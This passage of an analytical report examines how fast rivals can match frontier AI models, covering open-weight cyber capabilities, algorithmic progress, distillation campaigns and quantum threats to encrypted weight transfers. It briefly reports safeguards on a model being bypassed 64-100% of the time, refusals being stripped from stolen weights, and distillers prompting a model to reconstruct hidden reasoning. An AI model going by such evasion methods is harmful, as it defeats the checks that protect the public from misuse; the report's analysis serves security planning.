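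The first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview arrived much sooner. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were well short of it in June and July, but on 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai made the new model by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24% to 54% in two months. In Z.ai's tests on CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%.

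The CyberGym result is weak evidence of a match, because Epoch AI had already judged in June that the best models had nearly exhausted that benchmark. ExploitBench still shows differences between them. GLM-5.3's 54% can't be compared directly with the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, because the set-ups differed. Mythos 5 scored 78% in Z.ai's comparison, and Epoch AI considers it only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview would probably have scored well above 57% there. GLM-5.3 had probably closed more than half of the gap to Mythos Preview on this test, but not all of it.

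Anthropic's researchers nevertheless concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help. They say no model could do this at a sophisticated level before Mythos Preview. One might discount Anthropic's judgement somewhat because it competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but Epoch AI reported a similar ability in October. GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack the unfixed Firefox browser from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

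Barry's hacking index is less definite about whether other models have matched Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was out. Counting back from mid-October, when Barry's estimate was published, gives mid-March to mid-April, which just includes Mythos Preview's release. The evidence for a match is weaker still for long attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, when no other model had ever completed it. In July, Kimi K3 could complete only the first network, in one of ten attempts.

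The most worrying ability, building complete exploits without help, reached a downloadable model just under five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and somewhat longer after it was completed. Open-weight models may not have reached Mythos Preview's full level by then. If the harm depends on whether attackers can build complete exploits at all, the date a downloadable model can first do so matters more for the confidentiality horizon than the date one matches Mythos Preview's full level. This is only one case, but it is evidence against assuming that a seven-month jump adds seven months to D.

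### If developers stop publishing weights

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks. The company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, who called it the first case they knew of in which a Chinese developer publicly gave safety as the reason for a delay. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5.3 among August's open-weight releases.

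The delay added two weeks to a criminal's D, and the controls added little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai had described systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

A longer delay by one company would help only until another company published an equally good model. If Moonshot had never published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag on 3 December would have been at most about six months instead of three, because of Amazon's Ergo.

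A single decision about whether to release weights can still change the lag noticeably. In April 2026 Meta, once the leading publisher of open weights, offered its new model Muse Spark only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index, while the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.1, scored 149.9. At 14 points a year, the difference equals more than four months of progress. In September, however, Mozilla noted that a major US developer had returned to open weights during the summer, and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

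The lag would grow to years only if nearly every company capable of building such a model stopped publishing, by choice or because governments made them. Even then, D would not get longer for a state with capable laboratories of its own.

### If the gap in computing power widens

Open-weight developers already work with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which are speculative, are about 11 and 86 times as high. Kimi K2.5 still scored slightly above Grok 4 on the general index, less than seven months after Grok 4 came out.

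That is faster than falling training costs alone would allow. Ord estimates that these costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with an eleventh of the budget would need about 21 months to reach the same level, and one with an 86th would need more than three years. Open-weight developers must therefore have had other help, such as distillation or better-than-average training methods. A wider gap in computing power would be most likely to stretch D to years if that help also ran out, for example because the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models and rivals could no longer distil them.

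### If AI speeds up its makers' research

Faster progress doesn't lengthen the lag if everybody speeds up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend. Yet the open-weight lag on hacking tasks was shorter in mid-2026 than in 2025.

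The lag grows if one company speeds up and the others can't follow. This could happen if the company's best models did much of its research and it kept those models to itself. Suppose open-weight models trail by five months, and from month 0 one company progresses twice as fast as before while everybody else continues at the old pace. By month 12, the company has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Open-weight models reach that level in month 29, so D is 17 months for the model the company finished in month 12. For the model it finishes in month 24, D is 29 months.

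In this example, a published lag would reflect the change late. Even if the company released every model immediately, researchers measuring in month 24 would find open-weight models at the level the company had passed in the middle of month 10. They would report a lag of 14.5 months, half the newest model's true D. A company that used the published lag as D would stop guarding its newest weights more than a year too early.

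## How others catch up without stealing: algorithmic progress and distillation

A rival can match the capability of a developer's model without stealing its weights. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets the rival reach that capability with less computing than the developer used. The rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the developer's model. Both shorten D, but distillation works only if the rival can query the developer's model, while better methods help whether or not the developer releases anything.

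### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computing different methods need to reach the same score. If an old training method needs 100 units and a new one needs 25, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a compute efficiency gain of four. A developer can use the gain to reach the same capability with less computing or a higher capability with the same computing, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both ways.

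The best-known older estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), covers 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used over 200 results from two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They found that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. They also found that developers' growing use of computing contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

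In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied more recent models and measured the cost of running a benchmark rather than the cost of training. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To separate better methods from price competition, they repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, because any company can host those and profit margins should be thin. They then divided out the falling price of chips, which left a gain of about three times a year. They define algorithmic progress broadly and include distillation in it.

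Other estimates are similar. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports about 3.5 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about four times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho's team measured the cost of training models and Gundlach's measured the cost of running them. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

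*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, reports far higher figures. For each capability level on an Artificial Analysis index, it starts with the first model to reach that level and tracks the later models that did so with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16 times a year across levels, and by about 60 times a year in an average with subjective weights. Followers also try to match a level that has already been reached, so these figures are more relevant to D. But they probably include more than algorithmic progress, because the models that set these records could learn from their predecessors' outputs and published methods, and some developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks.

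### What the same model costs later

If a developer spends $500 million on a training run and chip prices stay the same, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the cost of reaching the same capability to about $167 million after one year, $56 million after two and $19 million after three. The table compares this with other rates, and the last column shows how long a rival with a tenth of the original budget would have to wait.

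| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it costs $50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli) | $200 million | $80 million | $32 million | 30 months |
| 3 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | $167 million | $56 million | $19 million | 25 months |
| 16 times (MIRI, median) | $31 million | $2 million | $122,000 | 10 months |
| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | $8 million | $139,000 | $2,300 | 7 months |

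Training a current frontier model is very unlikely to cost only $2,300 in three years, so the fastest rate can't be a steady trend. Over the first year, though, MIRI's rates fit the observed lags of two to ten months much better than the threefold rate does. This is weak support for MIRI's rates, because MIRI derived them from models that had caught up quickly. They express the speed of catching up in terms of computing but don't explain it.

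### Why cheaper training leaves a follower behind

The leader can use the better methods too. If those methods cut the cost of training a given model to a third within a year, a rival can then train the equivalent of the leader's $500 million model for about $167 million. But if the leader spends another $500 million at that point, it gets a model that would have cost $1.5 billion with the old methods.

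Growing budgets shorten the lag in months but don't remove it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. Combined with a threefold gain from better methods, that is growth of 12.3 times a year in effective compute, which is computing multiplied by the efficiency gain. Suppose a rival always has a tenth of the leader's computing and both use equally good methods. The rival reaches any level the leader has reached after

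12 × ln 10 / ln 12.3 ≈ 11 months

and stays 11 months behind for as long as these rates last. To get closer, it needs a larger share of the computing or some source of help that the leader doesn't have.

A small developer may also gain less from the same method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removed improvements from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate reductions would have predicted 21.7.

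Larger training runs gave a different result. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one, and the researchers estimate it was about 77 times at the computing levels of 2017. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of two in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵.

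Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with the most computing more than smaller ones. Their largest test model had only 29 million weights, so their figures for big training runs are extrapolations. The disadvantage of having less computing should also be much greater for a university or a criminal group than for a company like Moonshot, which trained Kimi K2.5 with perhaps an eleventh of the computing used to train GPT-5.

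The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which have far less computing power than larger companies. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as those two combined. Even a company that learned every new method on the day a rival released its model would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the rival kept improving.

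Followers do skip some of the experiments, because they learn from a public release what is possible. One of Epoch AI's examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to Cloutier and colleagues, an open-weight model, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, matched it after 8.5 months. The first version of R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers, though some move from the follower to the leader.

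Trained models also cost money to run. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold each year, because newer models are bigger and reason for longer. A rival that can afford to train such a model may still be unable to offer it to many people.

### How distillation works

In its original technical sense, distillation trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, explains that rivals can't do this through a commercial service, which doesn't give customers the necessary information. They train the student on the teacher's written outputs, usually in four steps:

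1. They write prompts that exercise the skill they want. Lambert considers this often the hardest part, and the sets used to train leading models have contained on the order of a million prompts.
2. They send the prompts to the strong model and collect its answers, with its reasoning if they can get it.
3. They filter the results, for example by running the code, checking the sums or having another model score the answers.
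4. They train the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as in ordinary language-model training.

In a small published example of distillation from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model to build 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve the 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Developers can reuse each expensive answer in any number of later training runs without another query.

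The second step is harder with models that reason before they answer, because most companies now hide the reasoning from customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes this hidden reasoning as the most valuable training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one way distillers try to get around the restriction, which is to ask Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from what Claude actually computed, but a student model can still learn from it.

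A teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria so that the scores could guide the training of another model. The student then learns from its own attempts rather than by copying the teacher's wording.

### What it transfers well and badly

Distillation works well for a narrow skill that the teacher model can demonstrate in writing. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). A model's "active" weights are the ones it uses for each token.

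| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. The MATH score alone would therefore overstate how much of a strong model's ability distillation can transfer to a tiny one. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of skills. Small distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that depend on remembering many facts.

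Distillation also works poorly for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that copying a trained model's visible behaviour is known to degrade badly over many steps. If the student model makes a small mistake at step 5 that the teacher would never have made, the teacher's examples don't show it what to do at step 6, and the mistakes accumulate. The student can learn to recover through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to do this practice itself, so its developer has to pay for it.

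Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. In *How distillation is used today*, he describes copied examples as the start of a long process and says they are most useful when a developer enters a field where its own model is weak. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Open research teams have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and training on some teachers' outputs can make the student worse.

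### What a distiller gains from having the weights

A thief who has the weights can run the model as it is, so he may not need to distil it. He might still do so to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or to add the stolen model's skills to one he is already building. Having the weights makes distillation much easier than it would be through a service.

The thief can use the original form of distillation, which trains the student on the probabilities the model computes at each step for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. A service normally returns only the token it picked, but the student also learns from the full list which alternatives were nearly as good and which were hopeless. The thief can also read all of the model's reasoning and use the model to score the student's own attempts token by token, which helps with mistakes that copied examples don't cover.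 He can turn off the model's refusals before he starts. The developer has no account to ban, and the thief can run as many queries as his chips allow.

Open-weight models offer the same advantages legally, and Lambert suggests that they may be easier to distil because people can modify them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling. Stolen weights are therefore most useful for distillation while they are much more capable than any open-weight model.

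### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, request records and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that other firms confirmed some of its findings. OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month, according to Just Security.

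On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named three more companies in a joint advisory. The table combines Anthropic's figures with details of the advisory from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | US agencies, September 2026 |
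| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges, on reasoning and grading | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million, on coding, tool use and vision | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, with 18 US models in all |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million, on coding and tool use | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
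| StepFun | Not accused | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also said that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

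The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company learned. In his reply to Anthropic, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion or so that his own team used for the comparable stage of training Olmo 3, an open model. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, although Anthropic had listed DeepSeek first in its account.

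The release dates cast doubt on the agencies' claim that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi models, including Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3's weights in July, and Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot may well have queried Fable 5 before releasing K3 but not had time to make much use of the answers.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used its findings to argue for controls on chip exports. The advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not be fully independent of it, since the agencies probably drew on the American companies' records. Reuters also found evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, AsiaOne reported in November. In an earlier review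 of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### China's reply

Chinese officials don't deny that Chinese companies distil. The Ministry of Commerce called the technique common and neutral and said that American firms use it too, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as unfounded, Stan reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators had told American officials that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual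 property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

The ministry is right that the technique is standard. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about fake accounts and breaches of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service, which restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. The legal question makes little difference to D, because how an answer was obtained doesn't change how much a student model learns from it.

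### How many months distillation saves

Nobody has measured well how much distillation helps a company catch up. A proper test would compare two models from the same company, trained alike except that one learned from a rival's outputs. No company has published such a comparison for a leading model.

People who know the industry disagree widely about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, describes outputs from frontier models as a fantastic starting point for reasoning but far from the main driver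 of Chinese progress. Zyphra distils too, so its staff have practical experience and a reason to play the issue down. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to frontier models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones with plenty of their own data.

Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying the effect of distillation. It tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer approach broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Its evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several improvements. Voters in head-to-head comparisons preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but other tests show a larger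 difference.

The growth rate of 12.3 times a year used above allows a rough conversion into months. A follower that stopped distilling would reach a given level about five months later if it needed three times as much computing, and about eight months later if it needed five times as much. If Lambert and the Zyphra researcher are right, the delay would be much shorter. A plausible range is therefore from a few weeks to about eight months, which is too wide to help much in setting a confidentiality horizon. The upper end may be too high, because the threefold gain from better methods already includes some distillation.

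*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) approaches the question with a model of what happens when a leader halts. The gap in capability, G, then shrinks at a speed of

v + δG

where v is the follower's own speed and δG is the help that reaches it from the leader, which the paper calls diffusion. This help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs longer to catch up than its original lag would suggest. If it was 6 months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, diffusion must have supplied about 80% of its speed at the start. The paper's own calibration gives 81%. But the 12 months is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the share follows from it, so this is no measurement. Diffusion is also a broader category than distillation.

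From April 2026, only selected customers could query Mythos Preview. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, could build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview could. By then, Fable 5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the public release of Mythos, had been on sale for about two months. Z.ai could have learned from Fable 5, from GPT-5.5 or from its own reinforcement learning, and nothing published shows how much each contributed. Distillation would look much less important if Z.ai had had no comparable model to learn from.

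Distillation may also shorten the measured lag more than the actual lag. A student model can approach its teacher's benchmark scores without learning how the teacher recovers from mistakes. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation could explain why testers find longer lags on private benchmarks, but leaked test questions would produce the same pattern.

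### Models on sale and models kept private

However well a developer guards a model's weights, competitors can copy some of its ability by querying it through the product and training their own models on the answers. This distillation can start very quickly after a release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

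Rivals can't collect millions of answers from a model that nobody outside the company can query, though they can still benefit from better methods, and somebody may break in or misuse an employee's access. Holding a model back therefore delays distillation by as long as the hold lasts. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a rival needs three months to collect answers and train on them, a developer that releases its model three months after training ends could face a distilled competitor in month 6. With a delay like GPT-4's, the competitor would appear in month 10.

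Private models therefore tend to have a longer D, and stealing their weights gives a thief a longer lead. If a developer stopped releasing new models, rivals could distil only its last public one, and would learn less from it as their own models approached its level. To go beyond that level, they would have to rely on their own research or on another company's products.

A model can be partly private, however. If a developer sells access only to a few dozen vetted organisations, a distiller has far fewer accounts to hide among than if the developer sells to everyone. Safeguards may also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills, because a distiller can't copy exploits that the service refuses to write. But the distiller can still copy ordinary programming skills, which are much of what a hacker needs.

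Distillers can also get some of a private model's ability indirectly. Lambert says that leading companies keep some models for internal use and use them to generate training data for the models they sell. A distiller who queries the product therefore learns something from the private model too. A competitor may also start selling an equally capable model first, so the developer alone doesn't decide how long that ability stays out of distillers' reach.

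## Recording encrypted weights now to decrypt them later

A thief who can't get into a developer's machines may still be able to copy the weights as they travel between machines. Developers encrypt these transfers, but the thief can store the encrypted data until somebody finds a way to break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It gives the thief a lead only if the wait is shorter than the catch-up time, which is roughly 3 to 14 months based on published lags.

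US agencies have become more definite about the threat. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), the NSA and two other agencies warned that attackers could target sensitive information now and use future quantum computers to read it. In December 2026 the NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026). An eavesdropper on a cable leaves no trace on the developer's machines, so the developer can't tell whether anyone has recorded its weights.

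### What the eavesdropper has to do

The developer copies a finished model from the training cluster to every site that will serve customers, which may include data centres owned by cloud partners. An eavesdropper needs a tap somewhere along the route and has to decide what to keep, because a busy 400-gigabit-per-second link carries about 4.3 petabytes a day, over 2,000 times the size of a two-terabyte model. A long, steady stream of about the right size, shortly before a launch, would be a fair clue that it contains the weights. Storing that one stream costs very little.

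Computers usually encrypt data in transit with a protocol called TLS 1.3. The sender and receiver first agree on a secret key, a step called key exchange. They then encrypt the file with a symmetric cipher such as AES-256, which uses that same key for both encryption and decryption.

Key exchange usually relies on elliptic curves. Both machines know a fixed point G on a curve. One picks a secret number m and sends the point mG, which is G added to itself m times, and the other picks a secret number n and sends nG. Each multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, so both get mnG and can derive the same key from it. An eavesdropper sees mG and nG but has to work out m or n to get the key. On a 256-bit curve, the best known method for an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far too many to be feasible.

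RSA, an older system, relies instead on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor introduced in 1994, lets a large quantum computer solve both problems by finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, the algorithm can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and they repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to calculate 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. The standard RSA key has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and its sequence takes far too long to repeat for an ordinary computer to find the period. A quantum computer can find it by processing many positions in the sequence at once. A similar repeating pattern in the multiples of G reveals m.

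AES has no known pattern of this kind. The best known quantum attack on it is a faster search for the key, which cuts the work for AES-256 from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, still far too many to carry out. Weights stored on a disk with AES-256 encryption are therefore at little risk of being decrypted if the developer protects the key.

Keys sent with the file are an exception. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one computer encrypts a file with an AES key, encrypts that key with the recipient's RSA key, and sends the encrypted file and key together. Anyone who saved both could open the file after breaking the RSA key.

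TLS 1.3 uses RSA only to prove a machine's identity. Someone who breaks an RSA key in 2032 could impersonate its owner from then on but couldn't read a session recorded in 2026. So for recorded transfers of weights, the estimates for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography matter more than the better-known ones for RSA.

### When a quantum computer could do it

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that a machine would need between a thousand and a few thousand logical qubits to break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Making that many logical qubits would take at least a few hundred thousand physical qubits, and perhaps millions.

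The newest designs need far fewer qubits. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) worked out the full layout of a machine for breaking RSA-2048. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, which rarely flip between 0 and 1 by mistake and so need much less error correction. The researchers compare their result with a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google. IonQ, another hardware company, has published a design for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography.

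| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | At most about 30,000 | 1 hour |
| IonQ | 256-bit elliptic curve | 20,000 | Under 26 days |

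Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that the number of qubits multiplied by the running time has fallen about 100,000-fold in fifteen years. The algorithm isn't in doubt. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attacks on RSA-2048 and on a common 256-bit curve in a form that a computer can check step by step.

The hardware is much less certain. The figure of 22,593 qubits assumes that a cat qubit flips by mistake only about once a century, which is far better than anything yet measured. If it flips about once an hour, the machine needs around 45,000. In *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, Ivezic (2026) points out that Gidney's estimate assumes a chip with no defective qubits. According to *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026), no published estimate accounts for the full range of measured error rates.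 A real machine would probably have to be larger than the designs suggest, and none of the designs comes with a date. The largest number anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site.

Forecasts of when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption have moved earlier. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (November 2024) cited experts who thought such a computer might arrive in 10 to 20 years, between 2034 and 2044. In *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) put the chance that RSA-2048 is breakable above 50% at some point between 2030 and 2032. Their dates come from a model that assumes rates of progress in hardware and AI, and they all have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products. I would treat 2030 as an early date rather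 than the expected one.

 

The US government's deadlines are also consistent with an early date. According to Grover and colleagues, an executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. The order excludes national security systems, which have a deadline of 1 January 2027 under the NSA's rules, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

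Even with a working machine, a thief would have to break every key that protected the transfer. Suppose a developer sends the weights over 1,000 parallel connections, each with its own key. At an hour per key, Pappalardo and colleagues' machine would take about six weeks to recover the whole file. IonQ's would take about 71 years. The first quantum computers of this kind will also be scarce, and a spy agency would have many other recordings to decrypt.

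### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is replacing its encryption soon enough. Let X be the number of years its data has to stay secret, Y the number of years it needs to switch to new encryption, and Z the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. The organisation is too late if

X + Y > Z

The sender will keep using the old encryption until year Y, and the last data it sends that way must stay secret until year X + Y.

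For weights, X is the confidentiality horizon, which is at most the catch-up time. The table uses 14 months, the top of the range for current models. It uses one to five years for algorithmic insights, because the studies of industrial secrets found that details leaked in about a year but technology took nearly five years to spread. The figure for users' conversations is an assumed 30 years, because someone who tells a chatbot about an illness or a crime at 25 could still be harmed by the disclosure at 55. The three right-hand columns show how long the data has to stay secret, depending on when the developer sends it.

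| Secret | X | Sent in December 2026 | Sent in June 2027 | Sent in December 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of a new frontier model | 14 months | February 2028 | August 2028 | February 2032 |
| Algorithmic insights | 1 to 5 years | Late 2027 to late 2031 | Mid-2028 to mid-2032 | Late 2031 to late 2035 |
| Users' conversations | 30 years | 2056 | 2057 | 2060 |

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say they will finish switching their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by June 2027, with critical systems done earlier. If they do, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in January 2030, the last weights they sent under that encryption will have stopped needing to be secret 17 months earlier.

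A company that waits until December 2030 to switch to post-quantum encryption fails the test. If the quantum computer arrives in January 2030, a thief with access to it could read new models within weeks of recording them, while they are still well ahead of anything he could download. So the quantum threat is mostly to models that developers will send around 2030 without having switched, and much less to the models they are sending now.

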